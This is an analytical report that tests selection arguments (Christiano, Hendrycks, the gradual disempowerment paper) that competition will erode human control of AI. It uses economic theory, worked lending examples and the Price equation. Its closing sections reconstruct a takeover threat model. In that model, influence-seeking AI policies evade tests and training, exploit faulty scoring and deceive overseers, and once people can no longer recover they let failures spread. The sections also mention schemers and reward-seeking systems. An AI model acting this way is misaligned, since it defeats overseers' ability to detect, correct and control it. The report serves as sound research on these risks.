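# Does competition remove human control? Testing the selection arguments of Christiano, Hendrycks and the gradual disempowerment paper

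## What the claim says and how to recognise it

Companies, governments and armed forces are giving a growing share of their work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act with some independence. Many still keep people in the process to approve decisions or stop a system that goes wrong. Several writers on the risks of AI doubt that this can last. They argue that people cost money and take time, so an organisation that keeps them in charge of its AI will eventually lose to a less careful rival that avoids the expense and delay. If this happens across an economy, or among states, people will end up controlling very little, although nobody wanted that outcome and no AI system seized power.

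The argument is supposed to hold even if every manager and minister would prefer to keep people in charge. But competition can remove human control in more than one way, and only some of those ways work regardless of what managers want.

### What counts as human control

For this claim, human control means that people set the goals of an organisation's AI systems and can understand, approve, correct or stop what those systems do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines the narrower notion of human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, resist the habit of trusting the system, and reverse or disregard what it produces.

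A signature on a form does not guarantee any of this. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. They also cite Bainbridge's 1983 observation about automation that the more a system can do, the less practised its operator becomes, and the less ready to step in when it fails. So a count of firms that require human approval will overstate how much control people have. People can also lose control inside a firm that has no rivals, through tedium and lost skill, which an argument about competition does not explain.

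Loss of control inside firms also falls short of disempowerment, the lasting loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Shareholders may still collect dividends from a company whose systems none of them understands, and voters may still regulate it. An argument that starts from competition between firms and ends with the disempowerment of humanity therefore also needs to include a step from loss of control inside firms to this wider loss.

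### The ancestor in economics

The reasoning is older than AI. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian asked how economists could predict what firms will do when managers cannot foresee the results of their own decisions. He proposed looking at the market, because profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their managers intended. He illustrated this with travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be, and a later visitor would think the surviving travellers had chosen wisely.

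Alchian noted that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits, and that it earns them by being better than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. For AI, this means that keeping people in charge can ruin a firm only if some rival does better by doing without them. If every firm in a market bears the cost, none gains an edge.

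Milton Friedman gave the idea a stronger form in 1953, when he defended the assumption that firms maximise profit against critics who pointed out that real managers make no such calculations. He replied that managers may act from habit or by chance, but firms whose conduct happens to fit the assumption will prosper and expand while the others lose resources, so economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a journal issue on business strategy, notes that Alchian expected selection to deliver relatively superior outcomes, while Friedman expected optimal ones. Schwesinger (2013), in *Natural and Economic Selection*, objects that adaptation by selection is "no innocent assumption", because history and structure limit the variants on which selection can work. Sidney Winter had already asked in 1964 what conditions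 Friedman's version would need.

The usual claim about AI is closer to Friedman's reasoning than to Alchian's. Alchian's would support the modest prediction that organisations with less human control will do somewhat better wherever control is costly, while the usual claim is that organisations which keep control will fail or be forced to give it up.

### Incentive, anticipation and selection

Suppose a lender's AI system decides 1,000 loan applications a day, and loan officers must sign off every decision. The sign-off costs $10 per application, or $10,000 a day. If the officers catch five bad loans a day, each of which would have lost the lender $1,500, the sign-off saves only $7,500 a day, so the managers abolish it. They are responding to an incentive, because removing human control saves money, and they would do the same if theirs were the only lender in the country.

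Now suppose each bad loan costs $3,000. The officers save $15,000 a day, so on the lender's own books the sign-off is worth keeping. But the managers hear that a rival plans to answer applicants within seconds, while their officers need two days. They expect to lose customers, so they drop the sign-off before any have left. This is anticipation. It depends on a belief about rivals that may be false, so a whole industry could abandon human control for fear of a competitor who never appears.

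In a third version, the managers refuse to change anything. Applicants drift to faster lenders, and the lender that keeps human sign-off shrinks until somebody buys it or it closes. Suppose that lenders without sign-off grow by 5 per cent a year while those with it stay the same size. If the two groups start with equal shares of the market, the lenders without sign-off will be about twice as large as the others after fourteen years (1.05^14 ≈ 1.98). The share of loans that a person signs off will have fallen from a half to about a third, although no lender has changed its practice. This is selection, and it is the only version that doesn't require a manager to decide against human control.

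Incentive and anticipation both work through switching, in which a competitor changes its own practice and stays in business. Selection works through differences in growth and survival. Copying has features of both. Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, since a practice can spread when others copy successful firms, even if no firm closes. This can be described as switching, because firms change their practices, or as selection, because the successful practice becomes more common. Both descriptions are defensible, but it is a mistake to draw conclusions about one process from evidence of the other, for instance to predict that careful firms will go out of business because they are imitating careless ones.

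A change in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software with its AI models, shows an incentive at work. Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve its actions. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most of its plans, so that an automatic classifier now evaluates each action and blocks those that look harmful. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, explains that reviewing every command keeps a person in the loop but becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approved 97 per cent of the requests anyway, and business customers on the new setting ship about 25 per cent more code changes. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and they do not measure the quality of the changes. Still, they describe a gain that a firm could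 want even without competitors. Users no longer approve each action by default, but they keep other forms of control, since they can choose a different default and still decide what the tool works on. By contrast, a firm that switched merely because it had read that Adobe and other companies use the new setting would be acting on anticipation.

Firms can also have an incentive to keep people in control. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* (2026) described a rule that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, after an internal briefing had linked a run of incidents to such changes. Amazon disputed this, telling Fortune (2026) that it requires no such approval and that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI. The case therefore does not prove that a large firm restored human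 control because doing so was profitable, but the reasoning is the same as in the example of the lender with the $3,000 loans. When errors are expensive enough, the cheapest arrangement includes a person.

### Why the difference matters for evidence

Human sign-off becomes rarer in all three versions of the lender's story, so we can't tell the cause from the decline alone.

An incentive should show up in a firm's accounts as a comparison between what reviewers cost and what they prevent, and firms without serious rivals should respond to it too. If managers are acting in anticipation of competition, they drop the sign-off before they lose customers, their internal papers mention competitors, and some of them may restore the sign-off if the threat never arrives.

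Selection is much harder to establish. An observer has to follow many firms for years, including the ones that close, and record which of them kept people in charge. Interviews are not enough, as Alchian argued about wages. Even if every businessman truthfully reports that higher wages did not change the size of his workforce, firms that use less labour will have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm changes although none of the respondents did. Lists of survivors mislead too, because firms can survive through luck alone. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, each pair playing until the scores are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

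Economists have run into the same difficulty with productivity, which tends to be higher where competition is stronger. Backus (2020) sets out two explanations in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* Competition may push managers to cut slack, or it may shift demand towards productive plants until the unproductive ones close. In the ready-mix concrete industry, Backus found no evidence of greater selection in more competitive markets, and measured productivity responded to competition directly. The result shows that a pattern that looks like selection can arise because firms change their behaviour, though it comes from an industry very different from AI and does not show that markets never eliminate weak firms.

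A cleaner test needs a comparison case in which success has no effect on what spreads. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), which studies AI agents competing in an artificial market, includes a neutral version of its experiment without incentives. The agents still vary and inherit traits, but they do not spread at different rates. Any trend in that version must come from the way variation arises, for example from a bias in how agents change between generations. A trend could also arise without selection in the lending market. If the supplier of the lending software ships its next release with human approval switched off, dozens of lenders could lose sign-off at once, for reasons unrelated to which lenders grew or closed.

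### Why the difference matters for remedies

If an incentive causes the loss of human control, the remedy has to change that incentive. A government could make lenders liable for bad automated decisions, tax decisions that no human reviews, or help make review cheaper and more accurate. Promises among rival lenders to keep human sign-off would achieve little, because each lender gains by dropping it whatever the others do.

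*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a related problem, in which firms that replace workers with AI erode the consumer demand on which all firms depend. Because each firm bears only part of the harm it causes, rational firms automate more than is good for workers or owners, even when they foresee the result. In the model, bargaining between the parties, retraining, a universal basic income and taxes on capital income all fail to fix this. Only a tax on automation works, because it makes each firm pay for the harm it causes to others. The model is about jobs, not control, and some of the remedies that fail in it might work under other assumptions. But it describes what Falk and Tsoukalas call an arms race, and the remedy works by changing each firm's payoff, without any firm having to be driven out.

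Lenders that act in anticipation of their rivals' moves can be reassured. If they would prefer to keep their officers and fear only being the last to keep them, a binding agreement, or a rule that takes effect for everyone on the same day, may be enough. Even reliable information about what rivals are doing could help, since the fear may be exaggerated.

If competition selects against firms that keep people in charge, persuasion and the goodwill of existing firms are not enough. Firms whose managers are persuaded will shrink, and an agreement among today's lenders does not bind newcomers. A remedy has to reach every competitor, including new and foreign ones, or remove the disadvantage, for example by steering public contracts to firms that keep people in charge. This is why the selection version of the claim worries people most, and it also requires the most evidence.

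### Three texts that make the argument

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes a society that keeps getting better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, until human reasoning no longer steers it and any state that slows down falls behind. He also warns of what he calls influence-seeking, patterns of behaviour that work to expand their own influence and can come to dominate a system unless something suppresses them.

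Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that rivalry will lead corporations and militaries to hand decisions to AI agents, and that natural selection among those agents will favour selfish ones. He describes all three mechanisms within about a page: companies drop oversight for efficiency, they adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and companies that resist lose out.

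Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they depend on people's work and participation, and that AI could end this dependence. They expect those who give in to the pressure to reduce human involvement to displace those who resist it. They list as a separate effect that firms and individuals stop investing in human skills they think AI will soon replace.

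This report asks whether competition, in markets and among states as they actually work, would remove human control by the route each text describes. That is narrower than asking how likely a catastrophe is, and we can judge the texts' reasoning in a way that we can't judge that probability. People could lose control of AI through a technical failure or a deliberate handover even if every selection argument were unsound, and a sound selection argument about lenders would not settle what happens to humanity.

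## The conditions a selection argument must meet

In his Yale doctoral thesis, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Sidney Winter worked out what must be true for selection to leave only firms that behave as Friedman supposed. Winter recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that close studies of firms already gave little support to profit maximisation when he began. He built simple formal models of an industry under selection and found that Friedman's conclusion depended on assumptions about several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned.

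In *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971), Winter listed the assumptions of a selection model for a competitive industry and proved a theorem from them. In *Competition and Selection* (2018), he described the saying that a firm must maximise profit to survive as an informal summary of the conclusions of a whole class of such theorems, and stressed that the theorems need strong assumptions. The claim that firms must give up human control or go out of business has the same form, so it needs the same kind of assumptions.

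### Rules, actions and survivors

Winter distinguished a firm's rules from the actions they produce. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, traces this step to the economist Edith Penrose, who criticised Alchian's argument in 1952. Alchian had allowed firms to behave at random. Penrose replied that competition could not then eliminate the badly adapted ones, because elimination takes time and a firm that acts differently every year has no fixed character for competition to act on. Winter therefore gave each firm lasting rules for matters such as pricing, investment and research, which produce different actions in different circumstances.

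In Winter's model, firms that make profits grow by reinvesting them, firms that make losses shrink, and firms that break even keep their size. The industry stops changing when every remaining firm breaks even. Tokumaru describes a case where this happens with three decision rules surviving. Only one of them is the profit-maximising rule, but the other two do just as well at the price that happens to prevail. Friedman's conclusion therefore fails even in a market where selection works properly, because firms can take the most profitable action without following the profit-maximising rule.

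The same can happen with human control. Suppose a strict lender sends every application to a loan officer, while a calculating lender does so only when the expected saving exceeds the $10 that a review costs. As long as every application is risky enough, both lenders review everything and earn the same profit, so competition cannot favour either. If their AI systems improve until most reviews are expected to save less than $10, the calculating lender stops making those reviews and the strict lender keeps paying for them. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their earlier profits. A long record of successful firms with human control is therefore only weak evidence that human control will survive. A few prosperous years without it are also weak evidence that it will disappear.

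Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, returned to Winter's critique and elaborated on the circumstances in which selection could favour maximisers. He added that in an evolving population it is not obvious what counts as maximising behaviour. Most arguments about AI can avoid that problem, since they need only the comparative claim that firms without human control do better than firms with it.

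### Six conditions

Winter's critique and the work that followed it suggest six conditions that a selection argument about human control has to meet.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Variety | Some competitors keep human control and some do not. |
| Persistence | Competitors, or their copies, hold to their practice long enough for selection to act on it. |
| Effect on profit | Human control itself lowers profit. |
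| Growth or survival | Competitors with higher profits grow faster or last longer. |
| Stable ranking | Doing without human control remains more profitable as competitors, prices and rules change. |
| No steady return | New entrants do not keep bringing human control back. |

If one of these fails, human control may still disappear, but through an incentive, through anticipation or by accident.

**Variety.** Selection can only favour behaviour that some competitor already shows. Blume and Easley (2007) write in *Market Competition and Selection* that if no firm maximises profit, no market can select a profit-maximising firm. Likewise, if a law requires every lender to keep officers and every lender obeys, no lender can outgrow the others by doing without them, however expensive they are.

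A selection argument must also explain where new variety comes from. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, note that selection often reduces variety, and they argue that an evolutionary explanation must show how a population replenishes it. Suppose the officers of various lenders review anything from 20 to 100 per cent of loans, and the lenders that review least grow fastest. Eliminating the other lenders can bring the industry down to 20 per cent but no further. To go lower, some lender has to try reviewing 10 per cent, and later some lender has to try reviewing none. An argument that ends with hardly any human control must therefore explain why firms with ever less of it keep appearing. Usually the explanation is that managers or software suppliers keep trying to cut it, so the outcome depends partly on deliberate change.

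**Persistence.** In a later paper that Tokumaru quotes, Winter insisted that natural selection could not happen without some causal link between one generation's characteristics and the next's. In business this link comes largely from routine. Researchers at what is now Carnegie Mellon University found in the 1950s and 1960s that managers and staff at large firms set inputs, output and prices by following standard operating procedures and negotiating the rest locally, rather than by calculating the best option each time. Winter drew on this work and on later psychological research showing that people come to act automatically when they often do the same thing in the same circumstances.

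Winter also distinguishes a written procedure from the routine that people actually repeat. A lender's manual may keep requiring an officer's approval for ten years while the officers gradually go from reading each file to clicking through a list.

The condition fails if lenders keep reversing their practice. Suppose they dismiss their officers whenever few borrowers default and hire them back whenever defaults rise. Lenders without officers may then grow faster in good years, but a year later they have officers again, so lending without officers gains no lasting share. A single firm doesn't have to keep the practice forever, though. If new branches, imitators or customers of the same software adopt it, selection can act on the copies.

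**Effect on profit.** Human control must affect the profit of the whole firm. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) points out that firms receive profits and losses, while the people inside them are rewarded only through the firm's accounts and incentive schemes. Competition therefore cannot act on human sign-off separately from the rest of the firm. If the officers who sign off a lender's decisions cost $2,500 a day more than they save, and its revenue is $500,000 a day, the net cost is 0.5% of revenue. Cheaper funding or a better website could easily be worth more than that, so a lender that keeps its officers could still outcompete a rival without them.

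A practice can also spread or vanish because of what accompanies it. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* cites an argument from evolutionary theory that harmful traits can "hitchhike" on useful ones. Suppose the lenders that dropped their officers also have the best data on borrowers. They win because of the data, and sign-off disappears even though it was worth its cost. An observer might wrongly conclude that human control was too expensive. The remedy would be to give the lenders that kept their officers access to the data.

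Luck can further disrupt the connection. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on skill and luck. When good or bad luck persists and is occasionally extreme, the best results are due more to luck than to skill, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

**Growth or survival.** A difference in profit has no selective effect unless it changes how fast firms grow or how long they last. Barnett found that large organisations, which enjoy institutional protection, fail less often even when they are weak competitors. A big bank that keeps its officers might therefore survive for reasons unrelated to their cost.

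Selection also depends on risk, since the practice with the highest average profit is not always the one that lasts. Blume and Easley report a result by Dutta and Radner, who studied firms with random profits whose owners decide how much to withdraw. Owners who maximise the expected value of their dividends leave only a limited reserve in the firm, and a run of losses eventually exhausts it.

Human control may work partly as insurance of this sort. Suppose a lender without officers grows by 10 per cent in nineteen years out of twenty and loses 80 per cent of its capital in the other, because of an error that nobody caught. Its average growth is 5.5 per cent a year (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 80). But over a typical twenty years, with one such error, its capital grows only to 1.22 times its starting value (1.1^19 × 0.2). A lender with officers that grows by a steady 3 per cent a year reaches 1.81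 times its starting value (1.03^20).

Whether selection favours human control can depend on how closely the failures of firms without it are linked. If there are many lenders without officers and their disasters come at different times, the group still grows by about 5.5 per cent a year and outgrows the cautious lenders, even though its members keep collapsing. If they all rely on the same AI supplier and the same error hits them in the same year, the group fares like a single lender, and the cautious lenders outgrow it.

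**Stable ranking.** The most profitable practice has to remain the most profitable as the market changes. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter modelled firms that follow decision rules and search for better ones. In their model, the most profitable firms tend to drive out the rest. But they also observed, in a passage Blume and Easley quote, that the ranking of rules by profit may change with market conditions. Nelson and Winter reached the result Friedman wanted in a model where prices are fixed and every firm can use the same technology, so one kind of firm is always the fittest.

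Suppose most lenders have dropped their loan officers, and their automated systems reject applicants with irregular incomes. The few lenders that still employ officers can pick the creditworthy borrowers from this neglected group and charge them more. The officers now bring in money, though they were a burden when every lender had them. Penrose recognized that firms act on their surroundings and provoke reactions, so anyone who predicts which firms will survive must also foresee those reactions. She thought economists knew too little to do so.

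**No steady return.** New firms must not keep reintroducing the losing practice. Suppose four lenders each have $100 million in loans. Two have officers who sign off on loans, and these do not grow. The other two have no officers and grow by 10 per cent a year. After a year, the lenders with officers have $200 million in loans and the others have $220 million. But if regulators license new lenders only if a person reviews their loans, and these newcomers lend $20 million in the same year, the total under human sign-off is also $220 million, and its share is still half. If newcomers add a tenth to the lending under sign-off every year, the share stays at half, even though it falls steadily among the original four lenders.

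New firms can therefore restore human control or introduce practices with less of it than any existing firm has. Selection alone does not determine which they will do.

### Selection when prices respond

The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected to Friedman's argument in 1957. He said that if economists believe in profit maximisation because firms that do anything else lose out to competitors, they should "postulate that basis itself" and work out where it leads. Profit maximisation may follow in some circumstances and not in others. By the same reasoning, a writer who relies on competition to make a claim about AI should describe who grows, by how much and at what prices, rather than assume from the start that firms with human control have disappeared.

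In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley modelled an economy of workers and capitalists. Workers supply inputs such as labour and spend all they earn, because they can neither save nor borrow. Each capitalist owns one firm, buys inputs in one period and sells the output in the next. Firms cannot raise money from outside, so each can buy only as many inputs as its retained earnings allow. Doubling the inputs doubles the output, and everyone foresees future prices correctly. Firms may maximise profit or follow any of a wide range of other rules.

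Blume and Easley proved that profit maximisers win in this economy under certain conditions. Suppose two firms have equally patient owners, and one of the firms maximises profit. If the other firm never earns more from the same sum at the same prices, and again and again earns less by at least some fixed proportion, its share of the economy's capital shrinks towards zero. This holds even if the two firms are in different industries.

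The selection argument requires owners to be equally patient, because a firm's survival depends on how much its owner reinvests as well as how much it earns. In Blume and Easley's worked examples, each owner reinvests a constant share of revenue, so the firm's growth factor is that share multiplied by the gross return. Suppose one lender dismisses its officers and earns 12 per cent, and its owner reinvests 90 per cent of revenue. Its growth factor is 0.90 × 1.12, or about 1.01. A second lender keeps its officers, and so human control, and earns only 10 per cent, but its owner reinvests 95 per cent. Its growth factor is 0.95 × 1.10, or about 1.05. If they start at the same size and nothing else changes, the second lender will be about twice as large after twenty years, despite earning two percentage points less each year.

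A firm can also survive because nobody else makes its product. If two firms each make a different good that consumers cannot do without, neither can disappear, whatever rules they follow. As one shrinks, the price of its good rises until its returns recover. A service that only people can provide would survive for the same reason, if customers wanted it strongly enough.

Blume and Easley's theorem concerns who survives. They also found that the economy need not settle into the efficient state that textbooks describe, because every change in the size of firms changes prices, and prices change which firm earns more. In their simplest example, one firm makes mostly good x, another makes mostly good y, and people want the two together. When the first firm grows too large, x becomes plentiful and cheap, so the firm makes a loss and its retained earnings fall. The second firm then overproduces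 y.

The strength of this effect depends on how readily consumers replace one good with the other. Blume and Easley measure this with a parameter ρ, which falls as the goods become harder to substitute. The economy converges to the efficient state if ρ is above −1.49. Below that, the firms' shares swing back and forth for ever, and at still lower values the swings become chaotic. With ρ = −3, for example, their equations imply that if the first firm begins with 60 per cent of the capital, it has 40 per cent in the next period, then 81 per cent, then 33 per cent, even though both firms maximise profit throughout.

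Another of their examples has four firms, two with efficient technologies and two with technologies that a combination of the efficient ones could always beat. When consumers have great difficulty replacing one good with the other (ρ below about −7.6), only the two inefficient firms survive in the long run. This is probably because each efficient firm specialises heavily in one good, so price swings hurt it more than they hurt its less specialised rivals. An entrepreneur who brings one of the efficient technologies into an economy made up of the two inefficient firms can start with a third of all the capital and still lose it. If the two efficient firms merged, however, they would balance their output and drive the others out.

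These examples show what can happen but not how often it does. They also depend on goods that people use together, whereas a loan reviewed by an officer and one approved by a machine are mostly substitutes, so there is little reason to expect cycles between lenders with officers and lenders without them. The wider result still applies, because the profitability of a practice depends on how common it and its rivals have become. A cost comparison made while nearly every firm has human control therefore does not determine the outcome when few have it. The examples also weaken any assumption that whatever wins must be efficient, since selection could eliminate human control even if it were better for the economy as a whole.

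### Outside capital

Friedman made one exception to his rule, for firms that receive outside resources. Such support is common in modern economies, through shares, loans or subsidies, so Blume and Easley added a market for loans and investment to their model.

If all investors foresee returns correctly, they invest only in the firms with the highest return, and inefficient firms never operate. Blume and Easley point out that even in this case, which looks like the best possible one for Friedman, no selection takes place, because "the market gets it right from the outset." The outcome comes from investors' foresight rather than from elimination.

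When investors disagree about future returns, a firm's survival depends on whether the investors who believe in it keep their wealth. Blume and Easley give an example with two investors. The first always forecasts the prices that would prevail if everyone were rational. The second always puts 87.5 per cent of his savings into an efficient technology and the rest into an inferior one. The second investor's presence moves prices away from the first investor's forecast, so the first puts too little into the technology that pays best. Unless the first investor starts with about 99.9 per cent of all wealth, the second is never driven out of the market, and the inferior technology continues to receive money.

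An investor whose forecasts were correct no matter what everyone else did would fare better. In another example, such an investor gradually displaces one who backs badly run firms. Blume and Easley doubt that anyone has this ability, since it requires knowing how every irrational investor will behave. In their 2007 survey, they add that when people can trade on every possible future event and are equally patient, only investors with correct beliefs survive. When such trading is limited, over-optimistic investors may push asset prices so high that sensible investors choose to spend more now and save less, which shrinks their share of wealth.

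Whether human control survives therefore depends on investors' beliefs and preferences as much as on costs. A lender with expensive officers can last for decades if a state fund, a charity or its own members supply capital on easy terms. A lender that has replaced its officers with AI can lose money for years and still expand if investors expect the technology to pay off later. It can then undercut a more profitable rival that relies on retained earnings. In that case, the faster growth of firms without human control is evidence of investors' expectations, which the firms' profits have not yet confirmed.

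### Separating selection from switching

Suppose all this has been settled for an industry where the share of work under human control has fallen. Selection may explain part of the fall and switching another part. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published a formula that separates the two. Hodgson and Knudsen cite Price's work for the technical definition of selection.

In words, the change in a population's average trait has two parts. The selection part is the covariance between the trait and growth, which is negative when members with more of the trait grow less. The second part is the average change within each member, where members that grew more count for more. To get the change in the average, one divides both parts by average growth:

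Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

Here z is a firm's trait, in this case the share of its loans that a person signs off, and w is its growth factor, so w = 1.1 means growth of 10 per cent. A bar marks an average over all firms, Δ marks a change, and E is the average of the expression in brackets. If the firms start at different sizes, each is weighted by its starting size.

Take the four equal lenders again, without any newcomers. Two have sign-off (z = 1) and do not grow (w = 1). Two have none (z = 0) and grow by 10 per cent (w = 1.1). The average trait is 0.5 and the average growth factor is 1.05. The average of w times z is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and the covariance is that figure minus the product of the two averages:

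Cov(w, z) = 0.5 − 1.05 × 0.5 = −0.025

No lender has changed its practice, so the second part is zero. The change is −0.025 / 1.05 = −0.0238, so the share of loans under sign-off falls from 50 to 47.6 per cent, entirely because of selection.

Now suppose that one of the two lenders with sign-off abandons it during the year and still does not grow. The covariance is the same as before, because it uses each lender's practice at the start of the year. Δz is now −1 for the lender that switched, so the second part, the average of w times Δz, is −1 / 4 = −0.25 instead of zero. The total change is (−0.025 − 0.25) / 1.05 = −0.262, and the share under sign-off falls from 50 to 23.8 per cent. One lender's switch accounts for 0.25 / 0.275, or ten-elevenths, of this fall, which is ten times the effect of the difference in growth.

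The proportions depend on the details of the example. If the lender that switched had started growing faster at once, the share under sign-off would have fallen to 23.3 per cent, and switching would have accounted for about 96 per cent of the fall. Over a longer period, selection would account for more of the fall, provided that the lenders did not all switch in the meantime. How long selection takes in real markets is a separate empirical question.

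The Price equation is true by arithmetic for any set of figures, so it cannot identify causes. A negative covariance may arise because officers cost money or because firms without them happen to have better data. A large switching part does not prove that competition was unimportant, since the lender may have dropped its officers because it saw its rivals growing. The simple version also requires every firm at the end of the year to correspond to one at the start, so an analyst has to count newcomers separately.

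The split also depends on what one counts as a member of the population. Suppose a single lender has branches with officers and an online arm without them, each with half of its loans. The online arm grows by 10 per cent and the branches stay the same size. The lender's share of loans under sign-off falls from 50 to 47.6 per cent, as it did among the four firms. In data on whole firms, this fall would appear in the second part of the equation, as a change within one lender, although nobody there altered a procedure. In data on each part of the business, it would appear as selection. An investigator needs both levels of data to tell whether people gave up control or the operations they control grew more slowly than others.

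## Reconstructing Christiano's story of gradual failure

The Price equation needs a population whose members grow at different rates. In arguments that competition will remove human control, those members are usually firms or states. In Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019), the most important population is made up of patterns of behaviour inside AI systems, and rivalry between firms hardly appears.

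The story has two parts: the drift towards measurable goals ("going out with a whimper") and the spread of influence-seeking ("going out with a bang"). Both assume that AI spreads widely through the economy before disaster strikes, and that people have failed to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want.

### Part I: measurable goals

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, Christiano notes that police can cut reported crime without preventing crime, and that people's wealth on paper can grow while their real control over resources does not. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so he expects the gap between measurable goals and real ones to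 widen. In his story, companies that pursue profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and legislators are left with convincing stories about problems they have not solved.

People notice and respond by improving the measures and restricting the worst abuses, and for a while this works. Christiano thinks the repairs eventually become too complicated for human reasoning and depend on trial and error, which again selects for something measurable.

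This process does not require competition. A world government could tell its AI systems to reduce reported crime and get a police force that suppresses complaints. Officials would have an incentive to adopt such systems because the results look good. Competition between firms could speed up the process, since a firm that manipulates customers may take them from one that does not, but Christiano's argument does not depend on it.

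Christiano brings in competition between states in one clause. He expects popular movements for reform and allows that some states may really put on the brakes, but he writes that these states "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". This claim matters because, if it were false, one cautious state could keep human control, do reasonably well and give others a model to copy. Christiano doesn't argue for it. It requires a large growth gap between cautious and incautious states that lasts while both sides react to each other. Even if it is true, some states with human control might survive, because a state can fall behind without disappearing.

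Christiano adds that the AI-run system is optimising for the appearance of prosperity. The cautious state could therefore be less far behind than it appears from its rivals' statistics, though a lag in military strength would be harder to dismiss.

He gave fuller reasons in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, who asked why people could not take work back from AI. Christiano answered that if nothing else gets things done as efficiently, people have nobody comparable to hand the work to, and giving up AI together may be a very hard coordination problem. People may also be unsure whether things are going badly until the systems are strong enough to stop them. And if nobody can name a clear safety measure, he expects each developer to say that if it holds back, somebody else will do the same thing "even worse than us". This last reason depends on what developers expect their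 rivals to do, whereas uncertainty about whether things are going badly would be a problem even for a country with no rivals.

In the interview, Christiano also explains why early failures might not put people off using AI. He compares an AI system to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews but can still do a lot of useful work. If the employee deceives his manager in a weekly review and she finds out a week later, she can start judging him on a whole month, and that trick stops working. Every visible failure can be repaired in a similar way, so the systems remain profitable, and even a monopolist would have reason to keep using them. The remaining danger lies in deceptions larger or longer than any that people have seen.

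### Part II: influence-seeking

Part II is a selection argument. Christiano's examples of influence-seeking outside AI are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. In machine learning, he is concerned with policies, meaning ways of choosing actions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training searches through very many policies and keeps those that score well on some objective.
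2. Once the search reaches policies that understand the world well, some of them seek influence.
3. A capable influence-seeker scores well, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence.
4. Further training does not remove it.
5. Tests and monitoring do not reliably expose it.
6. Influence-seekers therefore go into use and gain more influence by being helpful, until people could no longer recover if many systems failed together.
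7. From then on good behaviour stops serving them, and a shock such as a war or a serious cyberattack sets off failures that spread from system to system.

People then lose control for good. The argument depends on several of the conditions that Winter's critique suggested. Premise 2 supplies variety and premise 4 supplies persistence. Premise 5 is a version of stable ranking, since concealment has to remain the better strategy while developers keep changing their tests. The argument also requires that there be no steady return of systems that do not seek influence. If developers could keep adding newly trained systems of this kind, they would dilute the ones that do seek influence.

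On premise 2, Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would turn up influence-seekers. They may be more common among possible policies because a wide variety of goals can lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. However, training modifies successful policies gradually, so it may settle on policies that do roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from influence-seeking. But he expects training to reach that level of sophistication eventually, and if the system's grasp of its goal is still imperfect then, making it slightly more influence-seeking would improve its score as much as correcting the goal. Overall, he finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

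### Does training favour influence-seekers?

Premise 3 is weaker than it looks because it implies only that influence-seekers score as well as policies that do what people want. Selection cannot favor one type over another when their scores are equal, as with the strict and the calculating lender.

Suppose one policy in ten seeks influence, and each round of training copies policies in proportion to their scores. If both kinds complete all 100 tasks, the share of influence-seekers stays at one in ten however long training lasts. Now suppose five of the tasks have faulty tests that reject correct work. Influence-seekers submit whatever passes and score 100, while the others do the job properly and score 95. After 43 rounds, influence-seekers are in the majority (0.1/0.9 × (100/95)^43 ≈ 1.01). The figures only illustrate how flawed scoring can give influence-seekers an advantage, since real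 training adjusts one network little by little and does not breed a population.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from 2025, develops this point. It treats an AI system's behaviour as the product of many internal patterns, each of which gains weight if training reinforces the behaviour it causes. When scoring is flawed, the motives developers intend do not earn the highest score, but several others can. A system may want reward or continued use for its own sake, which the essay calls fitness-seeking. It may be a "schemer", which wants something else in the long run and needs to stay in use to get it. Or it may have a patchwork of narrow habits that together happen to score well. Christiano's influence-seeking covers both schemers and systems that want influence for its own sake.

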